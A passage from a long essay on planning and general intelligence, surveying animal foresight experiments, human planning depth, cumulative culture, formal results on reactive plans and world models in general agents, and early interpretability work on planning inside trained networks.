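A fixed value for each tool can't explain that, because the best choice changed. A more elaborate learned rule, such as "after seeing this apparatus, take that tool", might explain it. The crows had practised the sequence of events beforehand, so they had some chance to learn such a rule. But a crow following it still has to remember what it saw and choose accordingly, which is more than Lind's ravens had to do. Each improvement of this kind narrows the gap between learning and planning, but experiments that offer a choice between objects may not be able to close it completely.

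Julia's boxes are stronger evidence in one respect, since she could not have chosen the right key from a stored value. But all the boxes were in front of her, and she was about to eat. The apes and ravens waited overnight for their reward and had to make only a single choice to get it. No animal in these experiments had to work out several unfamiliar steps for a need that would arise the next day, as people do when they pack for a journey.

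### Breakfast for scrub-jays

Western scrub-jays hide food and dig it up later, so researchers can test their foresight without teaching them to use tools. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton, Anthony Dickinson and a colleague tested eight of these birds. Over six days, each jay woke up three times in a room where it got breakfast and three times in a room where it got none. In the evenings it ate ground pine nuts, which it could not hide. Then one evening it unexpectedly got whole nuts and could hide them in trays in either room. On average the jays hid 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

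The birds had never hidden food in either room during the experiment, so they could not have learned that hiding it in the room where they went hungry was useful. Lind's mechanism for the stone doesn't obviously apply here. In a second experiment, one room always served peanuts for breakfast and the other always served dog kibble. When the jays got both foods in the evening, they tended to hide each food in the room that served the other.

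A jay could do this without imagining breakfast if it tended to hide food wherever it remembered being short of it, even though the behavior looks very much like Anna buying milk for the morning. That tendency would also explain the second experiment, since peanuts had been missing from the kibble room. It would prepare the jay for the next day in the same way that a tendency to hoard prepares a squirrel for winter.

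Another experiment from 2007 used the jays' appetite to test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Clayton let jays eat their fill of one food, then gave them a chance to hide that food and another. Some of the birds ate their fill of the second food before recovering what they had hidden, so they would then want the first. After one round, these birds began to hide more of the first food, even though they had just eaten their fill of it. Because they changed only after that round, they may have learned from finding the wrong food in their stores. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that an animal's present drive always determines what it prepares for.

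Attempts to find the breakfast effect in other jays have failed. Canada jays seem like ideal candidates because they store food for the winter, but when a Canadian group tested them with a similar procedure in a 2021 study, they hid more food in the room where food was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays did. In the same year, Piero Amodio and colleagues, including Clayton, reported two experiments with Eurasian jays. They designed the task so that planning for tomorrow and simply making up for past shortages would produce different patterns of hiding places. The jays followed neither pattern and spread their food roughly evenly.

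Species may differ. A Canada jay that stores food over a wide area for months might have little use for planning the next morning's meal. But the original finding rests on eight birds, and Eurasian jays had passed related tests before. The scrub-jay results remain the best evidence that a non-primate prepares for a need it doesn't yet feel, but they support that conclusion less strongly than they seemed to in 2007.

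### Preparing for either of two outcomes

Planning ahead often means preparing for more than one possible outcome, as when someone unsure about the weather packs both sunglasses and an umbrella. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested whether apes and children do this, using a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. A treat dropped in at the top could fall out of either of the two openings at the bottom, so an animal that understands both possibilities should put a hand under each. The apes usually covered only one opening and lost about half of the treats, while most four-year-old children covered both.

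An ape might cover only one opening for simpler reasons. Getting a treat half the time may be enough to keep it using one hand, and reaching with both hands could be awkward or unfamiliar. Later results suggest that the first test underestimated chimpanzees. When researchers gave them an upside-down U-shaped tube, more than half of the chimpanzees covered both ends on their own, although the researchers had expected them to need a partner.

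But an ape that covers both ends may just be putting its hands wherever treats have appeared. A better test compares cases with and without uncertainty. In *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021) let chimpanzees pull one rope or two, and concluded from their choices that the animals consider what might be the case as well as what is. In 2023, members of the same group reported an experiment at a sanctuary in Uganda in which each chimpanzee had two pieces of food to protect. A straight tube made it clear which piece was in danger, while a forked tube left it uncertain. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when the tube was forked.

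That comparison shows that the chimpanzees did not protect both pieces out of habit. But they could have done it by noticing that they didn't know which piece was at risk, without picturing two separate futures. That would be enough for many purposes. The planning programs described earlier, for example, deal with an unreliable cash machine by weighing outcomes without picturing them.

### Imaginary juice

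All planning depends on representing something that is not yet the case. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye published experiments testing this ability in Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols on a board and understood a good deal of spoken English. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, pretended to tip one of them out, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. About two thirds of the time he pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice, when guessing would have been right half the time. He also did better than chance with pretend grapes.

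To check whether Kanzi believed there really was juice in the cup, Bastos and Krupenye let him choose between a cup of real juice and a cup they had only pretended to fill. He usually chose the real juice, so he seems to have kept track of where the imaginary juice was without mistaking it for real juice.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who has spent decades comparing apes with children, was not convinced that this amounts to pretending. He thinks picturing juice while someone else pretends to pour it is different from keeping up a pretence oneself, and he would want to see Kanzi pretend to pour something. His doubt about pretending is fair, but it matters less for planning, which depends on the picturing. The larger difficulty is that Kanzi was one bonobo with an extraordinary education. He died in 2025, so researchers can't test the next step, which is whether he could use an imagined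 object to work out what to do with a real one.

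## What makes human planning general

The argument that human success comes from planning is based on achievements in which people combine facts from unrelated domains or design things nobody has seen before. For example, to sail to an island beyond the horizon, a crew has to combine what it knows about timber, rope, winds, stars and how long fresh water keeps.

*Instinct vs. Insight*, an extract from Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley's book *The Invention of Tomorrow* (2022), describes two dolphins that failed to reorder the steps of a task when they needed to. Bob and Toby had learned to get a fish by dropping a weight into a box and then poking a stick into it. A door closed about 15 seconds after the weight fell. When experimenters moved the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins still dropped the weight before swimming off for the stick, and they came back too late. They could have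 solved the problem by fetching the stick first, but they gave up after several failures.

The comparative claim predicts failures like this, but a fair comparison also needs evidence of how well people plan. Psychologists have estimated how many moves ahead people look in games and tested whether they collect what they need before they start. Each of these tasks uses a single board or apparatus, so they don't test whether people can combine unrelated domains in a plan. The evidence that people can do this comes mostly from history and everyday life.

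### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured planning depth using a relative of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers built a computer model of a player and adjusted it to match each person's moves. The model scores positions by counting useful patterns, looks ahead along the most promising lines, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. It predicted about 41 per cent of people's moves in games that had not been used to adjust it, far more than chance.

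The best-fitting models searched 4 to 6 moves ahead, counting the opponent's replies, so only two or three of those moves were the player's own. Over five sessions, 30 people began to look about one move further ahead, and their ratings rose by 90 points. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. These depths may be too high, because players reported looking less far ahead, and a version of the model that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives a lower estimate.

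People look even less far ahead in games they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented variations on one kind of game, with different boards and rules, and asked 238 people to judge, before playing, how fair each would be. The best model of their answers simulated about six complete games, looking only one move ahead at each turn to check whether a move would help its own side or block the other. It accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's average judgements, compared with 65 per cent for a model that searched about five moves deep. People's judgements were also reasonably close to the correct answers, where the researchers could calculate them. So shallow planning can be quite good if the planner knows what counts as progress.

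People can plan further ahead when they have to. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that in puzzles about collecting gems, people's first plans best matched a planner that looked just as far ahead as the puzzle required, up to a depth of eight. The low planning depths measured in games may therefore partly reflect how much effort people think a move deserves.

The same may be true of the two-tool problem that Martin-Ordas gave to children and adults. A small bucket with a reward lay at the bottom of a narrow tube sealed with foil. One tool could pierce the foil and another could hook the bucket, while two strips of paper were useless. When the tools were in another room, only 27 per cent of the adults took exactly the two they needed on their first visit. When the tube was in view, 67 per cent did. Almost none of the four- and five-year-olds did so in either case.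 All the five-year-olds and adults eventually got the reward, because they could go back for the other tool. Wild chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo usually arrive at underground termite nests with both a puncturing stick and a fishing probe, but they have had far more practice at that task than the adults had with the tube.

Someone who looks only a few moves ahead in a board game can still plan a career, partly because the steps in a plan can be much larger than a single move. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people break problems into subtasks, ignore details that don't matter for the task, and drop unpromising branches early. The plan "train as a nurse, then find work abroad" has two steps and covers years. Each step contains thousands of actions that the planner can leave until later. Large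 steps let a plan cover more time without a much deeper search, but they work only if the planner has concepts such as "train as a nurse" and knows roughly what follows from them, most of which people learn from others.

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, and found no difference in how strong and weak players searched. The strong players were much better at remembering positions. Later researchers found that experts do search more deeply, but still disagree about how much this contributes to their skill.

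### Practices that nobody designed

Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary anthropologist at Harvard, attributes humans' success to *cumulative culture*, in which people keep and combine useful changes over many generations until they have techniques that no one person could have invented. He thinks people who explain that success by one ability, such as language or rationality, are looking for a "magic bullet". *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), a broadly sympathetic review of his book *The Secret of Our Success*, summarises his claim that the products of cumulative culture, rather than individual cleverness, let humans live almost everywhere and dominate other species.

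His best known example is manioc, a root that is a staple food in the Amazon. It contains enough cyanide to poison people who eat it unprocessed. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, the traditional method is to scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then leave them for two days. Everyone follows this method simply as the way to prepare manioc, so few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning.

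A planner could do worse here than someone who copies. A cook who judged the purpose of each step only by what she had seen might reasonably decide that the two-day wait was a waste of time. The method could have developed without anyone understanding it, if families who processed their manioc more thoroughly stayed healthier and others copied them. This process needs no foresight, like natural selection, but copying can spread a change within a lifetime.

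Henrich also points to lost explorers, such as a US Navy party under Isaac Strain that got lost in the Darién jungle of Panama in 1854. The men were motivated and cooperated well, but they could not learn to feed themselves there. Their intelligence was a poor substitute for inherited knowledge of which plants to eat and how to prepare them. But the men were hungry and had only a few weeks to experiment, so the case is better evidence that planning needs knowledge than that planning contributes little.

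In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues in Lille tested whether a device can improve without anyone understanding it. They used a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could be set at any of 12 distances from the axle. Participants worked in 14 chains of five people, and each person had five attempts to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Everyone after the first person in a chain started by seeing the previous person's last two designs and their speeds.

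The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first people in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the maximum possible of about 154. But when participants had to say which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, the first people averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. People who inherited a theory about one relevant factor, such as keeping the weights close to the axle, tended to understand that factor better and the other one worse. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they saw little of how the other factor affected speed.

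This is good evidence that people can tune a device without a good theory of it, but weaker evidence about where devices come from. There were only 20,736 possible wheels (12⁴), each attempt gave a result in about half a minute, and participants mostly tried sensible designs. They also chose their changes with a goal in mind, so the variation was not blind.

Two later versions of the experiment complicate even the narrower result. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon report that understanding rose along with speed. For *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran 18 chains in Gothenburg and scored participants' written theories. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels, but scores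 on the original test were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. Their objection is convincing, but the faster wheels could explain the better theories, since someone who inherits a fast wheel can describe where its weights are. These participants also inherited a theory they could copy.

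### What copying leaves unexplained

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, in reply to Henrich and Derex, that people often need to know why a technique works in order to adapt it. Someone who has learned only the steps will struggle to tell which ones still matter when the usual pot breaks or the usual root is unavailable. Teaching that includes reasons therefore gives the learner part of a world model along with the routine.

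People can also make simple things without a teacher. In a basket-making experiment, untaught participants built working baskets and improved them over further attempts. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes this partly to their ability to predict the results of their actions. It adds that people are much less likely to work out a technique when they can't see why it works, as with manioc processing.

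Culture passes on tools and methods for planning. A calendar helps a farmer prepare for a season months away, and a written list holds more steps than most people can remember. Engineers learn to calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it. If a person brought up without any of this planned much worse, culture would explain part of the human lead in planning, and the two explanations would be compatible.

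Spaceflight is harder to explain by copying and small variation, although *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* observes that people often credit even humanity's reach beyond the planet to cumulative culture. Copying successful people works only if someone has already succeeded, at least partly. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, and a crew that got the journey nearly right could have died without anyone learning what to copy. The engineers had to work out in advance where the Moon would be, how much fuel the return would need and how the crew would breathe. They had to combine astronomy, chemistry and medicine in one plan, much of which had to be right the first time.

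However, the engineers inherited centuries of mathematics and decades of rocketry, and governments had paid for many of the earlier rockets as weapons. They also tested the plan in stages. Before the first landing, one crew orbited the Moon, another tested a lander in Earth orbit, and a third flew one to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Spaceflight is strong evidence that people can't have achieved everything through small changes they poorly understood. But it does not show that its planners had a better planning ability than people who lived 50,000 years earlier, who had much the same brains.

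### Whether generality is a threshold

Thane Ruthenis would say the delay occurred because people already had general intelligence but needed time to make use of it. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis models this on *Turing completeness*, a fairly simple requirement for computing systems. A system that meets it can run any program, given enough time and memory, while a system that falls just short can't, however large it is.

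The argument then goes roughly as follows. The world is too big to fit in anyone's head, so a mind has to summarise it, treating a mass of traders as a market or a series of chess moves as a strategy. These summaries follow new rules of their own, which nobody can list in advance. A general mind must therefore be able to form any new concept and use it in planning straight away. Ruthenis thinks people can do this and animals can't, because animals learn what to do with a new thing only by dealing with it. On this view general intelligence is also inseparable from pursuing goals, since every step of general reasoning needs some objective to aim at. (The objective can change from one moment to the next.)

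Ruthenis's example is a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses. Someone tells her the rules and gives her an hour to think before she plays against a machine that moves at random. She should win easily. She could see that the centre is a good square without practising, even in her head, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of an edge on two.

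The people in the experiment by Collins and colleagues did something very similar, and the model that matched them planned in an extremely simple way. This suggests that planning need not be the difficult part. But the researchers had programmed the model with the rules and a way to measure progress in this family of games. The participants had to work that out from a written description, and Ruthenis could say that doing so requires general intelligence.

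The main objection in the comments is that computers passed the threshold of Turing completeness long ago, and programmers have been combining them with general planning methods for decades. Examples include the General Problem Solver and AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings. Neither brought anything like the jump in ability that the argument predicts. The commenter thinks other animals may plan in much the same way as people but have less to plan with, because language let humans accumulate concepts and knowledge over generations. This accumulation was gradual, so it requires no threshold.

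These examples are slightly unfair tests, because people had to tell the General Problem Solver which actions reduced which differences, and no computer can run AIXI in full. They show that a general procedure achieves little without good knowledge and a practical way to search it, but they leave open whether the procedure is also necessary. Ruthenis accepts that the procedure achieves little alone, and replies that general intelligence is useful only on top of a rich world model and many learned shortcuts. But if the threshold has no visible effect until a mind knows a great deal, the gains will appear to come from the knowledge, which makes the threshold very hard to detect.

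Ruthenis also replies that language and culture could not have developed without general intelligence, so they can't replace it as an explanation. Another commenter asks why, if culture is enough, so few species have developed anything like human culture. There must have been some initial difference, but it need not have been in planning. Someone in the same discussion suggests hands, which made intelligence more useful to early humans than to an animal that could not make or throw much. Better imitation or an aptitude for language would also fit. Hands can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people pick up only a little human culture. But we can't tell from this whether apes lack a general way of planning or a way to learn what people could teach them.

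## What can be proved about general competence and planning

The claim that general intelligence requires planning backward from goals covers every possible general intelligence, including ones nobody has built. Experiments on apes, birds and people can show how those minds work, but a mathematical proof could cover every case. Theorists have asked how large a policy must be if it acts without planning, and what information a policy must contain if it can reach many different goals.

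### An action for every situation

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe everything that matters in Anna's life, such as whether she has milk and whether the shop is open. Those facts can combine into about a million states (2²⁰). A table of the best action in each state, like the policy that value iteration produces, works for only one goal. If any state could be her goal, the table would need about 1.1 trillion entries (2⁴⁰), one for every pair of a current state and a goal. Ten more facts would multiply the number of states by about a thousand and the size of the table by about a million.

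With a correct table, Anna could reach her goals as reliably as the best possible planner just by looking up what to do. So a general intelligence doesn't logically have to plan internally. The argument that it needs to plan has to be a practical one, either that the table would be too large to store or that nobody could fill it in without planning.

Matthew Ginsberg made the argument about size in *Universal Planning* (1989). Marcel Schoppers had proposed giving robots *universal plans*, which specify an action in advance for every situation. Schoppers imagined someone stacking blocks while a baby wandered around knocking them over. A universal plan would give a robot its next action wherever the blocks ended up.

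Ginsberg allowed the plan to be a circuit of simple logic gates connecting the robot's sensors to its actions, which can be more compact than a table. He then compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. If the robot has 20 yes-or-no sensors and only has to decide whether to act, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible plans, since each of the 1,048,576 situations can have either answer. There are far fewer small circuits, so most plans can't be implemented by one. By Ginsberg's formula, most plans for 20 sensors need at least about 31,000 gates. If another 20 inputs specify the goal, most need at least 15 billion, and with 100 inputs in total, the figure exceeds 10²⁷.

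He also doubted that the right action would depend on sensor readings in any simple way. If the baby keeps moving the first block while someone fetches the second, the person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom for a while. The right choice could also depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must observe, then think, and only then act, although he accepted that it could usefully store plans for all the reasonably likely situations.

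But most of the plans in his count are random lists of answers that would be useless to any robot. Ginsberg acknowledged that the same argument would seem to rule out planning, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He thought planning could work anyway, because the world is fairly predictable and people manage to figure out what to do.

### A program with 152 gates

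Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that predictability helps non-planning systems as much as planners. Ginsberg's counting argument would also rule out vision, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. But real images have a great deal of structure that a visual system can exploit.

One of Ginsberg's examples was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways, which he thought was too many to prepare for. Chapman wrote a program in one day, called Blockhead, that copies any stack of lettered blocks it is shown. He ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and it acts correctly in all of them. The part of Blockhead that makes the decisions has 152 gates.

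Blockhead uses a handful of visual markers to keep track of places in the scene. It finds the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, then looks for a spare block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of the spare one, it moves them to the table. It puts the spare block in place, moves its marker one block up the original stack, and repeats. It has no world model and never predicts what its moves will do. Because it moves everything on top of a useful block to the table, whatever is there, an enormous number of arrangements require the same action.

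The markers give Blockhead a small memory, whereas a universal plan responds only to the current sensor readings. Blockhead also relies heavily on its visual system, which can find a block with a given letter on request. Chapman simplified that system by letting it read the program's own record of the blocks. More importantly, Chapman worked out the procedure himself, for a single kind of goal and in a setting where putting blocks on the table never does harm. So Blockhead shows that a system can cope with a vast number of situations without planning or a vast table, but not that it can cope with a wide range of goals. Chapman agreed that people need to make and use plans for many tasks, though he thought the planning programs of the time were a poor guide to how people do it.

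### Why a small policy must sometimes be slow

In 1996, Jonsson and Backstrom settled part of this dispute in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They proved that, for some planning problems, no universal plan that is both small and fast can reach the goal every time it is reachable. Small and fast here mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes, as computer scientists widely believe, that the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to one of its lower levels.

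The problems in the proof look simple. The planner has to mark each statement in a list true or false so that the marks satisfy a list of conditions, such as "the first statement is true or the fourth is false". It can't change a mark later, so an early mistake can make the goal impossible to reach, as the wrong key did for the chimpanzee Julia.

Without the limit on size, a giant lookup table solves the problem. Without the limit on time, the agent can run a planner before every step, carry out the first action of the plan, and then plan again. The planner must find shortest plans, or the agent might undo its last step each time and go back and forth forever. A small policy that succeeds whenever success is possible therefore has to do a lot of computing before some of its actions. That computing need not be planning, and planning programs are not fast on these problems either.

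Bart Selman showed in 1994 that, under a similar assumption, no small and fast policy can always solve block-stacking problems in the fewest moves. This limit doesn't apply to Blockhead because it doesn't minimize the number of moves.

### Backward search inside a network

A neural network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of computing per decision. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Jiayuan Mao and three colleagues at MIT worked out how large a network needs to be to hold a good policy for problems with any number of objects. They turned backward search into a network in which each layer performs one step of regression, going from a subgoal to what must hold before it.

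The network needs more layers to handle longer chains of subgoals. It must also be broad enough to relate several objects at once, and the breadth it needs depends on how many conditions the search must preserve while it works on the next one. To uncover a block, for example, a robot must remove anything on top of the block above it, then empty its hand without covering that upper block again. The robot has only one condition to preserve, however tall the tower is.

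Block stacking therefore needs a network of fixed breadth, with more layers for taller towers. Delivery problems, in which trucks carry goods between cities, are similar. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is much harder. The player can't pull a box back, and a badly placed box may block the others, so the conditions to protect accumulate. Mao and colleagues conclude that no network of fixed size is likely to solve Sokoban in general.

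Networks trained on delivery problems with up to 10 cities were tested on larger ones. A network with three layers solved all the problems with 10 cities, but only 30 per cent of those with 30 cities and 23 per cent of those with 50. A network that gained layers as the number of cities grew solved them all. When the task was to uncover one block among 50, both types of network always succeeded, because moving blocks to the table at random eventually uncovers the right one. But the three-layer network took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for the deeper one.

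Some problems are easier because a simple rule identifies the right subgoal each time. The network can then reason backward from the goal without searching through alternatives, and it needs enough layers for the levels in the tree of subgoals rather than for all the steps in the plan. If every subgoal splits into ten smaller ones, a plan of 1,000 steps has three levels.

These results give sufficient network sizes, so they don't show that a network must contain backward search. A smaller network might use a shortcut, and the deeper networks in the experiments may have used their extra layers for something else.

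### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* what information any sufficiently capable policy must contain. They wanted to know whether Brooks was right that an intelligent agent can do without a model of the world.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each next state with some fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probabilities of moving between states under each action.

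A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its *depth*, n. A goal can also allow a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could either carry out the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem assumes that the agent is good at all goals up to some depth. Its *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must reach it at least 60 per cent of the time.

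The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two outcomes. Suppose a cash machine pays out on 70 per cent of attempts, and a researcher wants to know whether Anna has learned this. The researcher gives her a goal that she can reach in either of two ways:

- ring a bell, then use the machine ten times and have it pay out at most k times
- switch on a lamp, then use the machine ten times and have it pay out more than k times

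Anna can't influence the machine, so only her first action matters, because it commits her to one of the outcomes. If k is 0 she should switch on the lamp, and if k is 10 she should ring the bell. In between, she should change from lamp to bell at the first k for which "at most k" is the more likely outcome. The chance of at most 6 payouts is 35 per cent and the chance of at most 7 is 62 per cent, so she changes at k = 7. Without watching the machine, the researcher divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7.

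A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, Anna may bet on the less likely outcome if it is at least half as likely as the other. She could then change her bet at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. More attempts narrow the range but make the goal deeper. Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for using the machine and one for the result. The bell or lamp adds one more overall, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

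If P is the true probability, the theorem states that

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The bound is loosest when P is 0.5, as in this table:

| Depth of goals (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. A researcher can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result. This holds regardless of how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

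The agent may still know little about rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent with n = 101, which is more than four times the event's probability. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the conditions.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents with between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth up to 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents had been designed to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing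 model and gives no evidence about agents designed without one.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is undefined when n is 1, because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about agents whose goals always concern the state right after their next action. Such an agent can be perfect even if its behavior shows nothing about how likely any result is.

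Suppose Anna has one attempt to get cash and can choose between two identical machines. Either choice is best, whether both machines pay out 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. If one machine were better, she would need to know which, but not how often either paid out. More generally, any set of best immediate actions would also be best in a world where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

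The two theorems together suggest why simple animals can do well without much of a world model. They improve considerably on the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. As Richens and colleagues point out, that theorem shows only that the best controller always responds to the same state in the same way. By that standard, even a device that did the same thing in every state would count as a model. Many people nevertheless cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Leonard Savage's theorem about rational choice shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires, but not that the beliefs are true.

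### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. Such an agent's choices may not reveal what it knows. If Anna tosses a coin to choose between the bell and the lamp, she succeeds half the time whatever the machine does, so her failure rate is at most 0.5, even if the best policy would always succeed. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The bound is also somewhat looser, at 0.11 instead of 0.07 for a perfect agent with P = 0.5 and n = 101.

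Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The original goals have to include every order in which the payouts could come, and 25 payouts in 50 attempts can come in more than 100 trillion orders. The simpler goals involve only two sequences, a run of payouts or a run of failures. Suppose an agent always picks the likelier option. If it picks seven failures in a row over a single payout, but a single payout over eight failures in a row, the chance of a payout must be between about 0.19 and 0.20.

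The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if it sees nothing at all, because the goals in the proof have no time limit. After choosing the bell or the lamp, the agent can wander at random and will eventually come across the cash machine as often as it needs to. It could reach the goal without knowing that it had. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals are about what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks the same can then do perfectly well without knowing the probabilities. Penalties for taking too long might also make the result fail.

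Cifuentes's proof shows that these goals require little planning. Even when they contain a hundred subgoals, the agent doesn't have to work out a route through them, because it only needs to know one probability and make one sensible bet.

### From having a model to planning with it

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table could meet the theorem's conditions if it had entries for long sequences of subgoals as well as for single goals. Similarly, someone could redraw much of a town's street map from a driver's complete list of memorised routes, though the driver never uses a map.

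They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true of the finished agent, if a model means information that someone could extract from its choices. But the theorem still allows model-free training, since an agent can pick up that information by repeating what was rewarded. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people now use "world model" so loosely that even a policy can count as containing one. If the term is used that way, we learn less about how an agent makes decisions from finding a world model in it than the term suggests.

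The results about size strengthen the case for planning. A small policy that handled a huge range of goals would have to store its knowledge compactly and sometimes compute a lot before acting. Searching a world model is an obvious way to do both. But no theorem rules out the possibility that a large stock of learned shortcuts is enough for the problems that actually arise. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out which method it uses.

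It is also unclear how much the theorem implies about people, who are the best example of general intelligence we have. The bound for a perfect agent with goals of depth 5 is 0.35 when P is 0.5, which is hardly better than guessing. A useful bound requires good choices between much longer sequences. Few people could judge whether a machine that pays out 60 per cent of the time is more likely to pay out at most 29 times in 50 or at least 30 times, but someone who is bad at such bets could still plan a career or a Moon landing.

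The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other excludes many of the situations where planning matters most. Nobody can unsend a delivered letter, and a crew that runs out of air can't try again. The result also assumes that the environment stays the same, so an agent could meet the conditions and still be helpless if a shop it relied on closed for good. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that adapting to enough changes of that sort requires a model of what causes what. Together, the two results imply that coping with new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

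Finally, the theorem defines a general agent as one that reaches many different goals it is given, nearly as well as possible. This definition assumes the behavioural reading of the necessity claim, so the theorem can't be evidence for that reading. The theorem does show that such an agent must have certain information about its environment. A system that only answered questions might know just as much and be general in the ordinary sense, but the theorem would not apply to it because it doesn't act to reach goals.

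## Planning found inside trained neural networks

The world-model theorem does not settle whether a capable network plans with its model or just stores many good responses. Researchers can investigate this directly, because they can read and change every number inside a network. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. No programmer decides what these numbers stand for. If a network has learned to plan, the plan must be somewhere in its activations.

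### Telling a plan from a stored pattern

Researchers can look for a plan by training a *probe*, a small program that tries to predict something from a network's activations, such as a word the network will write later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network has a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a network that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future outputs, although writing them takes no planning.

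Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing it and seeing how the network's behavior changes. In *patching*, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In *steering*, they strengthen or weaken a pattern of activations that represents something, such as a particular word.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a language model. First, a representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later. Second, the representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to the future word, which Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would have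 written "is" whatever the capital was. Backward planning is a much weaker requirement than backward search, since no chain of subgoals has to connect the future word to the present one.

### A Sokoban player that works from both ends

The clearest case of planning is a network that plays Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the network by model-free learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and the network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

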